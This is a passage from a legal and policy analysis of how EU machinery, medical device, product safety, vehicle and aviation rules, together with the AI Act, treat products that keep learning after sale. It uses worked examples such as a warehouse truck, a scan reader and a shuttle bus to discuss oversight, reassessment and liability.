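|---|---|---|
| Frozen detector built in by the truck's maker | Maker assesses it alone | Notified body |
| Frozen detector sold separately | Notified body unless harmonised standards cover it fully | Notified body |
| Detector that retrains itself on site | Notified body | Notified body |
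| Route program without a safety function | Maker assesses it alone | Maker assesses it alone |

The first two rows differ because Part B lists protective devices that detect people, but not driverless trucks. Even under the narrow reading, a company that sells such a detector on its own would probably need a notified body, since few existing standards were written for machine learning, but a truck maker that develops the same detector in-house would not. The truck described here could therefore go on sale under the narrow reading without a notified body examining either of its learned parts, because the detector is frozen and the route program has no safety function.

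Updates make it less clear whether a machine is evolving by itself. It is not when the truck's maker retrains the detector on its own premises and a person approves the new version. But suppose the maker's servers retrain the detector every night on images from the fleet and install the result automatically. Each truck's model is frozen during the day, but the detector evolves from one day to the next without anyone approving the changes. It would be odd if the maker could avoid compulsory assessment just because the training happens outside the truck.

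The dispute also affects other duties. Under the narrow reading, a truck with a frozen detector and fixed routes would be exempt from the requirements on the one-year record and on correction at all times. It would probably also be exempt from the oversight requirements that the European Union has told the Commission to add by August 2028, because the AI Act treats a safety component as high-risk only if a third party must assess the product.

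### Guidance in late 2026

In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), trade associations wrote that they could not tell which systems points 5 and 6 covered, and that this affected basic choices in machine design. They wanted compulsory assessment to start at least 24 months after the Commission had settled the meaning of those points in its guide to the regulation. ETUC objected that nobody knew when the guide would be ready, so the delay could last indefinitely. It added that notified bodies can be accredited before harmonised standards exist, on the basis of their procedures, staff and trials on test models.

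The associations had good reason to want an answer before designing their products, but an open-ended delay would have exempted even machines that everyone agrees are self-evolving. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, a news page from a company that sells safety software, reports that the associations dropped the request about AI in early 2026 without giving reasons.

The guide to applying the Machinery Regulation is still unfinished. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group (2025), which is drafting it, expected first texts on AI in safety functions by 12 January 2026. Three months later, according to the group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026), the experts' positions varied so widely that the subgroup's leader had written a base text for them to comment on. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU)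 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November. One explains the five-year software log, but none covers AI in safety functions, and the notes on autonomous mobile machinery are also unfinished.

The European Commission confirmed in April that even a finished guide would not be binding. Until a court settles the meaning, the cautious choice for a maker with a frozen detector is to go to a notified body. This takes time and money and may prove unnecessary. But if the maker does its own assessment and a court later adopts the broad reading, every truck it has sold since January 2027 will lack a compulsory assessment.

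## How do medical device rules treat software that keeps learning?

Most medical AI falls into a risk class that requires a notified body, whether or not the software keeps learning. Its makers can therefore rarely avoid one by freezing the software before sale, as a truck maker may be able to do with its detector. They need to know whether the notified body will accept a device that changes itself in use.

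Two EU laws from 2017 govern medical device software that keeps learning. The Medical Devices Regulation covers most devices, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers tests on samples from the body, such as blood. Their requirements for software are almost identical.

Suppose the maker of the scan reader adds a learning function. The software scores each area of a scan from 0 to 100 and marks any area that scores above a threshold, which is 50 on the day of sale. Radiologists accept or dismiss each mark. The software raises the threshold when they dismiss many marks and lowers it when they accept nearly all of them. The model that calculates the scores does not change, but after six months two hospitals may see different marks on the same scan.

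### General duties that do the work of oversight

Both regulations require makers to design software that performs repeatably and reliably for its intended use. In *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, the law firm Hogan Lovells explains that assessment used to focus on whether a device gave the same result under the same conditions, an approach it considers unfit for devices that change continuously. Under a strict reading, scan-reading software with a shifting threshold is not repeatable. A more workable reading is that the software's performance must be repeatable, so it may mark the same scan differently in June and December if it still finds the promised share of tumours.

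Neither regulation mentions human oversight of learning. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which member states coordinate how they apply the device rules, acknowledges in joint guidance with the EU's AI Board that these rules do not explicitly address risks specific to AI (MDCG, 2025). Several general duties still partly fill this gap.

| Task | General duty in the device rules | For the learning scan reader |
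|---|---|---|
| Foresee what the device may learn | Risk management throughout the lifecycle | The maker works out how far the threshold could move |
| Check that it still works | Clinical evaluation, which the maker keeps up to date | The maker compares the marks with later biopsies |
| Notice changes in use | Surveillance after sale, under a written plan | The maker tracks the threshold at each hospital |
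| Refuse a change | Notified body's approval of changes that could affect safety or performance | The maker asks before widening the range of the threshold |
| Help people judge the output | Reduction of use errors, instructions, information on training | Radiologists can see the current threshold |

The Danish Medicines Agency's *FAQ on AI in medical devices* describes clinical evaluation as an ongoing process in which the maker must have enough evidence for as long as the product is on the market. Evidence from the first version may therefore no longer be enough once the threshold has moved. Makers of devices in the higher risk classes must also summarise their surveillance findings at least once a year, but a device that learns daily can change a great deal in that time.

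These duties fall almost entirely on the maker. The maker must give a radiologist usable information, but no provision expressly requires a button that pauses the learning. The approval duty is also poorly suited to software that keeps learning, because the notified body must approve a relevant change before it happens. If the threshold moves by a point each week and every move could affect safety, the maker would need an approval every week.

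### Can a notified body certify a device that learns in use?

Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, wrote *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a questionnaire for makers, with its German counterpart, IG-NB. They reported that makers have found it difficult to prove conformity for devices that update their models in the field. Notified bodies therefore do not consider such devices "certifiable" unless the maker takes measures to keep the device operating safely within the scope of the validation in its technical file. Each notified body decides case by case.

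The exception is more useful than it first appears. The maker of the scan reader could confine the threshold to the range from 40 to 60 and test both ends on the same scans. Suppose the software marks 96% of tumours at a threshold of 40 and 90% at 60. Let S(t) be the share of tumours with a score above the threshold t. Raising t can only remove marks, so for every threshold in the range

S(60) ≤ S(t) ≤ S(40),

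and the software finds between 90% and 96% of the tumours in the test, wherever the threshold settles. The same reasoning gives limits for false marks. Two tests thus cover everything the function can learn, provided that the test scans resemble the hospital's own and that 90% is good enough for patients.

A device that retrains all its parameters has no such pair of extremes. Its maker would have to test each new version before it is used on a patient's scan, and the device would then be receiving updates rather than learning freely in use.

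Even a small range of thresholds can matter. Among 10,000 scans with 100 tumours, the software misses 4 tumours at a threshold of 40 and 10 at a threshold of 60. If the radiologists who are supposed to catch its errors are tired and dismiss marks too quickly, the software learns from those dismissals and moves towards 60, where it misses more tumours.

Team-NB and IG-NB also ask whether a device's predictions change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a device warns nurses that certain patients are about to deteriorate, and many of them recover because the nurses treat them. If the device learns from these outcomes, it may treat its correct warnings as false alarms. The notified bodies suggest looking for such shifts and, if necessary, observing a control group that the predictions do not affect. A control group would give cleaner data, but withholding useful warnings about patients could be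 hard to justify.

Other questions concern the people who oversee the product. Makers should describe the intended users, including the level of human oversight, and working conditions such as stress, shift work and frequent changes of staff. They should check in usability tests whether people blindly trust the product or verify its results. For the period after sale, the notified bodies ask about drift, the thresholds at which the maker will act, and whether the medical standard used to judge correct answers is still current. The last question could reveal a problem that the scan reader's own data would not show, for example if pathologists changed their definition of a suspicious growth.

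The questionnaire is not compulsory and is presented as best practice. It cites no law or standard for some questions, including how the maker determined the boundaries of safe operation, which is the central question for a device with limited learning. Two notified bodies could therefore reach different conclusions about the same scan reader without either being clearly wrong.

### The joint guidance of 2025

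Seven months later, the MDCG and the AI Board explained how the device rules and the AI Act work together. Their guidance is not binding, and the dates it gives for high-risk devices were set before the Digital Omnibus.

MDCG goes a little further than the AI Act on human oversight. Recital 73 of the Act recommends built-in constraints only where appropriate, while MDCG says, without that qualification, that oversight measures should guarantee constraints the system cannot override. In the scan reader, the software that adjusts the threshold should not be able to change its own limits of 40 and 60.

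MDCG also treats oversight as one way of managing risk, so safer design comes first, as under Article 9 of the AI Act. It advises that software for a highly autonomous surgical device should not allow human intervention in critical parts of an operation if this would leave the patient at risk. For example, an immediate halt while the device is closing a blood vessel could cause bleeding, so the surgeon may need a command that makes the device finish closing the vessel and then stop.

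The AI Act exempts changes from a new assessment if the maker planned them and had them assessed at the outset. In its most important answer for learning devices, MDCG applies this exemption to the device rules as well, so a pre-determined change does not count as a change to the certified device. If the maker has documented the range from 40 to 60, the tests at both ends and how it will monitor the threshold, the software can adjust itself without weekly approvals. This fits the notified bodies' condition that a device must stay within what was validated.

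The legal basis for this route is weak, however. The exemption is in the AI Act, and a court would not have to accept MDCG's extension of it to the device rules. Another problem is that, for many devices in the middle risk classes, the notified body examines the technical files of only a representative sample before it issues a certificate. MDCG confirms that this also applies to high-risk AI. If the scan reader's file was not in the sample, it is doubtful whether anyone has assessed its planned changes. A cautious maker would ask the notified body to review the plan specifically.

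### Who does what in a hospital

MDCG warns against confusing the AI Act's "deployer" with the "user" in the device rules. The hospital is the deployer of the scan reader, and the radiologist who works with it is a user. A patient who uses a learning device at home is a user but not a deployer, so the device's maker cannot count on a trained overseer.

The maker and the hospital otherwise share the work as the AI Act provides. MDCG emphasises that the maker should advise on training and, where relevant, look for interactions with other AI systems. For example, a second program might sort scans by urgency and send the difficult ones to a specialist. The other radiologists would then see mostly easy scans, and their decisions would move the threshold in a way that may not suit the difficult ones.

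These roles change if the hospital builds the software itself. Under certain conditions, a hospital can make a device for its own use without a notified body. According to MDCG, such a device is not high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 14 does not apply to it. The hospital must still meet the basic safety requirements of the device rules, including repeatable performance. This leaves a considerable gap, since a large hospital has the scans and specialists to build a learning tool. MDCG recognised the risks and promised further guidance.

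### Change control plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for planned changes. Congress gave the procedure an explicit legal basis in December 2022, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software two years later. A maker can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application.

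A plan has three parts. The maker first describes each intended modification, which for the scan reader would be a threshold that moves between 40 and 60. It then sets out a protocol for handling data, retraining, testing against pass marks, releasing the change and informing users. Finally, it assesses the modifications' benefits and risks, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. The FDA's guidance allows for automatic changes and for changes that differ between hospitals, so in principle it covers learning after sale.

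An early example is Caption Guidance, software that shows medical staff without specialist training how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable images of the heart. The FDA authorised it, along with a plan for later modifications, in February 2020, almost three years before the new law. Most AI devices that the agency authorised up to 2025 had no such plan.

Under such a plan, most of the oversight happens before sale, when the agency approves the method of change, so nobody at the hospital has to approve each step. If hurried radiologists push the scan reader's threshold to 60, the change still complies with the plan, so a good plan would also pause the learning when the share of dismissed marks suddenly rises.

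The EU has no comparable template. MDCG expected future EU guidance to build on work by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), to which both the FDA and the EU belong. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) covers the stages from deployment and monitoring to a device's retirement. A common format would let makers write one plan for both the FDA and a notified body.

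### The proposal to move devices to Section B

On 16 December 2025, the Commission published its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, notes that one amendment would move both device laws to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly.

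The proposal would require the Commission to take those requirements into account when adopting acts under the device rules, according to *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, an overview by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, that the AI requirements would effectively move into Annex I of the device rules. That may eventually happen, but a duty to consider the requirements when writing rules does not by itself give a hospital a stop button or a trained overseer.

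On 7 May 2026, Parliament and Council agreed in the Digital Omnibus negotiations to keep devices in Section A, and the final Omnibus did so. Gleiss Lutz concluded that the broad exemption would not happen. But the separate proposal on devices remained before the legislators. Parliament's health committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, as RAPS reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December.

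The Council adopted its position on 8 December. The same day, TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing organisations, criticised it in *Medizinprodukte* for reducing independent checks and lowering safety requirements for AI. This criticism suggests that some relaxation for AI is still under discussion, through Section B or another route. Parliament and Council have not yet agreed on a final text, so devices remain in Section A at the end of 2026.

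Industry mainly argues that the two laws duplicate each other. In *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, Hogan Lovells warns that complying with both would make regulation more complex and delay products. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Medical devices to get softer AI compliance regime, EU Commission proposes* that the proposal reflected longstanding concerns in the sector. Notified bodies are also short of capacity, according to Alexey Shiryaev of the notified body DNV, quoted by Medical Device Network. Delay also harms patients if the scan reader would have found tumours that radiologists miss. But Shiryaev expects that building AI expertise now will improve later assessments. DNV welcomes closer alignment of the two laws, which does not require taking devices out of Section A.

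TÜV-Verband would prefer to reward makers with a proven record of quality through fewer checks and lower costs, instead of lowering the requirements for everyone. Its members earn money from testing, so it has an interest in keeping independent checks. Its suggestion only partly suits learning devices, because a maker's good record with frozen software is weak evidence about software that changes itself.

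The move would reduce patients' protection most in the hospital, because the hospital's duty to assign competent overseers comes from the AI Act. Data protection law would still govern the patient records from which a device learns, but the AI Act's specific duty to examine training data for bias would no longer apply directly. Neither would its protection of fundamental rights other than health. If the scan reader performed worse for one ethnic group, the device rules would treat this mainly as a problem of safety and performance.

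The move could also disadvantage makers of learning devices. MDCG's exemption for pre-determined changes depends on a provision of the AI Act that does not apply directly to products under Section B. Unless the revised device rules include their own provision for planned changes, the scan reader's maker could again have to seek approval each time the threshold changes.

The Commission's power under the Digital Omnibus to limit duplicated requirements is less drastic than the December 2025 proposal, because a requirement is dropped only after someone shows that the device rules contain an equivalent. The proposal would remove the requirements together and let the Commission decide which to restore. Equivalence would be easy to argue for surveillance after sale, which the device rules regulate in detail, but much harder for human oversight of what the software learns, which they do not mention.

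## What do the rules for consumer products, vehicles and aircraft say?

Unlike the medical device rules, the EU's general law on consumer products mentions learning, but it does not mention human oversight. The rules for driverless vehicles define in detail what a human operator may do. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from how much authority the people in charge keep.

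### Consumer products

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the General Product Safety Regulation, has applied since 13 December 2024. It replaced one of the laws in which the Commission had found gaps in 2020. It covers the safety of consumer products to the extent that no other EU law does.

Companies may sell only safe products. A product is safe if it presents no risk in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, or only the minimum acceptable risk that goes with that use. Article 6 lists eight aspects to consider when judging whether a product is safe. The last, which applies when the nature of the product requires it, is "the evolving, learning and predictive functionalities of the product".

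The Low Voltage Directive covers many electrical devices, but the EU's general product safety regulation still applies to aspects such as self-learning if the directive leaves them out. For example, an electric blanket might learn that its owner turns it up at about three o'clock on cold nights and, after two weeks, start doing this by itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) give a similar example. The regulation also applies to low-risk AI products and to software such as chatbots.

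The blanket's maker has to consider that some owners are old and feel heat poorly, because Article 6 also lists vulnerable consumers. The maker must also consider use after the first night, because the definition of a safe product includes the actual duration of use. A fixed maximum temperature that the learning cannot change would deal with most of the danger. The maker does this risk analysis itself, without a notified body, and keeps the file up to date for ten years.

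Article 6 requires the maker to consider learning but does not prescribe a result. Neither Article 6 nor Article 9, which sets out the maker's duties, mentions human oversight. The maker need not show the owner what the blanket has learned, or provide a button that pauses or erases the learning. An authority could still argue that a particular blanket is unsafe without such a button, but it may not call a product dangerous merely because a safer version was feasible or a rival product carries less risk.

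Relying on design makes sense here because the owner of the blanket is asleep when it heats up. Consumers are also neither trained nor required to oversee products. But a reset button costs little and would help an owner who has noticed a problem. The AI Act does not fill this gap. The general regulation is not on either of its lists of product laws, so a product that falls only under that regulation cannot become high-risk as a product.

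The Commission's guidelines mention learning functions only in passing, but their advice on technical files is relevant. A maker needs one file per model, and a separate file only for units produced with different features that may affect safety. Two blankets that have learned from different owners were identical when they left the factory, so one file covers both. That file is of little use unless it describes everything a blanket could learn.

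After sale, the maker must investigate complaints and report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health. These duties work for a blanket that burns someone but less well for gradual changes, because an owner who wakes up too hot will probably turn the blanket down instead of writing to the maker.

### Toys and mental health

In its 2020 report, the European Commission also wrote that product law should explicitly cover risks to mental health. It was concerned about people who live or work with humanlike robots, and noted that older people feel safer when they control their daily routines and know about them in advance. A robot that keeps adjusting its schedule could therefore cause distress without physical contact.

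The recitals to the EU's General Product Safety Regulation mention the mental health risks of connected products, especially for children. In its guidelines, the European Commission explains that a product's design should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep.

A hypothetical talking toy bear learns which stories keep a child listening. After a few weeks, it has learned to stop each story just before the ending, and the child loses sleep by staying awake to ask for more. The bear has no defect and does what its designers intended.

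The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets new rules for toys that apply from 1 August 2030. The legislators deliberately left specific requirements on AI hazards to the AI Act. Manufacturers cannot avoid that Act's high-risk classification by following harmonised standards and assessing their own toys.

The bear's maker can make a better argument, as the maker of the truck's route program could, that the story program has no safety function and has not malfunctioned. If this argument succeeds, Article 14 of the AI Act does not apply to the bear, and the toy regulation has no specific rule to replace it.

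The toy regulation's general requirement would still apply. A toy must not endanger a child's health when the child uses it in a foreseeable way, throughout the period of foreseeable use. For toys that fall under the AI Act, the maker's safety assessment must take account of children's particular vulnerabilities. The maker must also update the assessment when relevant information, potentially including parents' complaints about bedtime, becomes available.

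Mental health appears in a recital, while the hazards that Article 25 requires makers to cover are chemical, physical, mechanical, electrical and so on. The list is not exhaustive, so an authority could add sleep loss, but it would have to argue for including it. In its press release *Toy safety*, the European Parliament said that makers should protect mental health "where appropriate".

If a notified body has certified the bear, it must review the certificate at least every five years, and sooner after a change such as new components. Learning does not change the components, and few children play with the same bear for five years. At home, only parents oversee the bear. The regulation provides for warnings that a toy needs adult supervision, but parents cannot see what a bear has learned the way they can see that a child is climbing too high.

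### Driverless vehicles: operating limits and operators

Under type approval, a carmaker cannot sell a type of vehicle until an authority has examined and approved it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies this procedure to fully automated vehicles, which drive without supervision by a driver. It covers vehicles that work within a predefined area or on a predefined route, and cars that park themselves in predefined car parks.

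The European Commission amended these rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment*, from the information platform Connected Automated Driving (2026), reports that the amendment removed the limit on the number of self-parking vehicles. Recitals reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, add that several definitions had to change to match work at the United Nations. The definitions described here are the 2022 versions.

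The maker must specify the system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions it was designed for, such as weather, places and times of day. Suppose a shuttle bus is designed to run between a railway station and a hospital in daylight and in no more than light rain. If heavy rain begins, the shuttle must bring itself to a safe stop or otherwise limit the risk.

This approach addresses some of the distribution shift that affected the truck's detector. The definition of operational safety expressly includes missed detections caused by fog, rain or shadows, even if no part has failed. The approach helps less with a change that nobody listed as a condition, such as a fashion for dark winter jackets.

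An operator on board or in a control room may switch the system on or off, change the itinerary and ask for a safe stop. If the shuttle stops behind a parked van and proposes to pass it, the operator may confirm the manoeuvre while the shuttle is stationary. After a safe stop, the operator may also have the shuttle move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h. The operator may not drive, and the system steers and brakes throughout, so a delay in the video link does not delay steering or braking.

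In its application, the maker must explain when the system will call on an operator and how the two will communicate, so the authority examines oversight before sale. Member states keep the right to regulate how the vehicles operate in traffic, so how many shuttles one operator may supervise is largely up to national law.

Under the 2022 text, vehicles that have a driver's seat but can also drive themselves may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill, so the system cannot return control of a moving vehicle to someone who is asleep. Cars that return control while moving come under other rules, such as UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. It normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 280 metres in ten seconds.

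### How safe is safe enough on the road?

The vehicle rules set a benchmark that the AI Act lacks. They define risk as "unreasonable" if the overall risk to passengers and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. An authority can therefore ask for a comparison with human drivers, although collecting enough evidence is difficult.

Suppose manually driven shuttles on similar routes injure someone once in every 2 million kilometres. The calculation for the truck's detector showed that n trials without a miss limit the miss rate to about 3/n. By the same reasoning, the driverless shuttles would need

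3 × 2 million = 6 million km

without an injury to show, at 95% confidence, that they are no worse. Twenty shuttles that each travel 50,000 km a year would need six years. As with the detector, each new version of the software would in principle restart the count.

No maker can wait that long, so the European Commission relies heavily on traffic scenarios. The maker chooses scenarios that cover ordinary situations, rare critical ones and component failures, and tests the system in them, partly by simulation. It must also have a safety management system, meaning internal procedures for finding and controlling risks. Once the vehicles are on the road, the maker collects data on their performance and reports to the authorities. The early evidence is therefore provisional, and these reports have to show whether the maker chose the right scenarios.

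### Updates and learning on the road

The maker gives the approved software an identification number so that an authority can tell which version a shuttle is running. UN Regulation 156 requires the maker to check whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if it does, to return to the authority before releasing the update. A retrained pedestrian detector would almost certainly need this step, while new colours on the passengers' screen would not.

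The articles of the 2022 regulation neither allow nor forbid a vehicle to change its own driving model in use, but in practice type approval leaves little room for it. An authority approves a type, and vehicles belong to the same type only if their driving systems do not differ in essential characteristics. If each shuttle learned its own way of judging gaps in traffic, the fleet might soon stop being one type. Two shuttles with the same identification number would also drive differently, so the number would no longer indicate how a shuttle drives.

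Makers can still retrain a copy on the shuttles' recordings and submit the new version for approval. Limited learning in the vehicle might also be possible, such as adjusting a shuttle's departure times to demand. The regulation treats trip scheduling as separate from driving, so a mistake would mainly make passengers wait longer.

### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations voted for the first global rules on fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that a shared validation method should prevent countries from developing separate approaches.

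The regulation, provisionally number 185, is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months to object. The regulation will fail if more than a fifth of them object, so its adoption will not be certain until the end of January 2027.

The maker must present a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on this case, safety management and monitoring in service than on tests with fixed pass marks. This suits learned behaviour, because a maker could train a system to do well on a fixed test without making it safe elsewhere. But it requires more judgement from the authority. Countries recognise each other's approvals under the UN agreement, so if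 one authority accepts a weak safety case, the vehicles can end up on roads in many countries.

Several questions about oversight remain open. A list of further work, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, includes remote assistance, which the original rules do not address, as well as system updates and the thresholds for them. A hospital shuttle with nobody on board depends on both remote assistance and system updates, so the EU's rules on operators are more complete for such vehicles.

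The negotiators are still discussing the return of control to a person. One proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would make the car stop safely, rather than start a handover, if too little time remains. It would also halt activities such as watching a film as soon as the handover begins. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that a guide to interpreting the rules was still a draft in September.

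### Aircraft: how much authority people keep

EASA set out its approach in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper for companies seeking approval for systems that use machine learning. The paper sorts these systems into three levels, each divided in two, by how people and the system share decisions. The table applies the levels to a hypothetical program that helps pilots divert to another airport.

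| EASA level | The diversion program | Authority of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1A: supports the analysis of information | Highlights worsening weather at the destination | Full |
| 1B: supports decisions | Ranks the airports within reach | Full |
| 2A: cooperates with the pilot | Enters the new route once the pilot has chosen | Full |
| 2B: collaborates with the pilot | Adjusts the plan and carries out parts of it under the pilot's supervision | Partial |
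| 3A: acts by itself, with a safeguard | Diverts the aircraft and alerts the pilot if it needs help | Limited |
| 3B: acts without supervision | Diverts and lands the aircraft alone | None |

The step from 2A to 2B changes the pilot's job most. In cooperation (2A), the division of tasks is fixed and the program works towards the pilot's goal. In collaboration (2B), the pilot and the program can reassign tasks during the flight, so each must keep track of what the other is doing. A pilot who wrongly thinks the program is handling the radio may miss a call from air traffic control. The concept paper therefore includes detailed objectives for communication between the two.

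The levels describe a system's authority, regardless of whether it learns, so a 3B system may never change after approval and a 1A display could in theory adapt every day. EASA limited the concept paper to models that developers train in advance and freeze before approval, so the paper includes no route to approval for an aircraft system that learns in operation. As with the shuttles, the developer can still retrain a copy and seek approval for it.

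This is stricter than the approach to medical devices, where a maker may be able to certify learning within tested limits. The stricter approach is easier to justify in aviation because the same program may run on hundreds of aircraft, and pilots train on simulators that must behave like the real cockpit. If the diversion program changed its ranking after each flight, the pilots' training would gradually become outdated. However, a frozen program may keep recommending an airport whose conditions have changed until the developer retrains it or updates its data.

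In November 2025, EASA published its first rule proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal builds on the concept paper, also goes no higher than Level 2, and is meant to help industry meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. EASA planned a second proposal to incorporate the general specifications into the rules for individual branches of aviation.

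### How strong is a duty to "take into account"?

For cars and aircraft, which are in Section B, the AI Act requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain rules about AI in safety components under the sector laws. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026.

The AI Act had already added the duty to several articles of the civil aviation regulation. The Digital Omnibus added it to seven more, extending it to areas such as crew training, flight operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. In the recital, the legislators call this a technical correction to ensure that the requirements are "fully covered".

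Those words favour a demanding interpretation, under which the Commission should include every high-risk requirement unless it has a good reason to leave one out. The duty is also binding, so a court could annul rules if the Commission had ignored Article 14 altogether. But the Commission can take a requirement into account without adopting it. Suppose it considered whether a shuttle's remote operator should be able to override the brakes, as Article 14 might suggest, and decided that this would be dangerous. It would have complied with the duty, and the decision would probably be right. It could also reject a useful requirement, such as a log of what the system has learned, without breaching the duty if it gave plausible reasons.

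Under the same recital, the Commission is to respect the special features of aviation and not interfere with the existing authorities and assessment procedures. The duty has no deadline and does not oblige the Commission to adopt any rules. For machinery, by contrast, the Commission must add requirements that reflect those of the AI Act.

The duty also leaves out much of the oversight of a system during use. It covers the requirements for the system itself, including Article 14, but not the deployer's obligation to appoint competent overseers. For the shuttle, national traffic law or the conditions of its approval would have to impose that obligation. Aviation has fewer such gaps because it already has extensive rules on training and licensing crews.

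Timing and legal form limit the effect further. The Commission adopted both the 2022 vehicle rules and their March 2026 amendment before the duty applied. The duty covers acts of the Commission, but not UN regulations, which countries negotiate, or technical specifications, which EASA issues itself. Those regulations and specifications contain much of the detail on how an operator or pilot works with a learned system. EASA has chosen to align its proposal with the AI Act, although the wording of the duty does not require it to.

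The Omnibus is more specific about trials. Member states may let makers of vehicles, aircraft and other Section B products test high-risk AI in real conditions before sale, under a plan agreed with the authorities. Qualified people must oversee the tests, but the legislators left out the requirement, which applies to other high-risk systems, that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The omission makes sense for a shuttle that has already braked, but it also covers decisions a person could still reverse, such as a choice of route.

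## When must a changed product be assessed again, and who is liable for what it learned?

The maker of a driverless shuttle must return to the authority when an update affects something the authority approved. For most other products, no authority decides in advance whether a change needs a new assessment, so the maker, or whoever else changes the product, must apply a legal test. EU laws call a change that meets the test a "substantial modification", but their definitions differ and fit deliberate changes better than gradual learning. If the product then injures someone, liability law determines who pays.

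### The AI Act's test

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change after sale is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the assessed intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) describes a substantially modified system as a "new" AI system, which needs its own conformity assessment. According to Article 43, as reproduced on SpringLex (2024), the new assessment is required even if the current deployer keeps using the system.

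Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. The original provider stops being the provider of the modified system, but under the European Union's Digital Omnibus it must share documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. A hospital that retrains scan-reading software on its own initiative could therefore take on the provider's duties and be entitled to the original provider's help.

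Article 43(4) contains an exception for systems that keep learning after sale. A change is not a "substantial modification" if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The scan reader's threshold, which moves only between 40 and 60, fits this exception well. A frozen model that the provider retrains from time to time falls outside the exception's wording because it does not "continue to learn", but the definition of substantial modification already leaves out planned changes. *Update Opacity* (2026) therefore treats periodic retraining within fixed limits as a pre-determined change, alongside learning in use.

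Nobody can list every set of parameters a product might learn, so the provider has to describe the limits of the learning and the rule for accepting a change. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) proposes such a scheme for software agents used in lending. The agents may alter only certain parts of the software around a language model. A fixed rule admits or rejects each new version before use, and a log records both outcomes. The truck's maker could similarly document the map of permitted aisles and the program that checks every route against it.

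Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment. Wide limits on how the product may change spare the provider later assessments, but the provider must show before sale that the product is safe throughout the permitted range. If a notified body accepts wide limits on little evidence, it approves changes that nobody has examined.

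Gradual change is harder to classify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) considers it unresolved whether a provider has "foreseen" behaviour that drifts within limits but along an unpredictable path. The purpose of the exception suggests that the path matters little if the provider has tested the worst behaviour the limits allow, but that merely stating that performance may vary is not a useful assessment of the change.

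*Article 96* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The guidelines were still in preparation in June 2026, when Schnurr suggested that they list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as guidance on medical software already does.

### The machinery test

The Machinery Regulation sets a higher threshold. Under the definition adopted by the European Parliament and Council, a physical or digital change is a substantial modification only if the maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. In addition, the danger must require one of the following:

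- new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system
- additional measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

This makes sense for a press with a faster motor, which may need a new light barrier wired into its controls. It fits learned behaviour badly, because the maker can often correct such behaviour with a software change. If the truck starts to drive behind the packers, the maker can close the passage on the map or lower the speed limit there. Neither measure adds a guard or a protective device, so the new route is arguably not a substantial modification, however dangerous it was. The route could count as one if making the passage safe required an extra laser scanner wired into the brakes.

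The Commission proposed a much broader test in 2021. Under the text reproduced by EU Monitor, an unforeseen change was substantial if compliance with the essential requirements "may be affected" as a result. The truck's new route would probably have met that test, as would many software changes that turned out to be harmless. Each such change could have made a warehouse responsible for a new assessment.

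The legislators kept similar wording for importers and distributors. A dealer that retrains a truck before reselling it becomes its manufacturer if compliance "might be affected", while a warehouse that does the same retraining may not become one. A business that makes a substantial modification must declare on its sole responsibility that the machine complies and follow the conformity assessment procedure for that kind of machine. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

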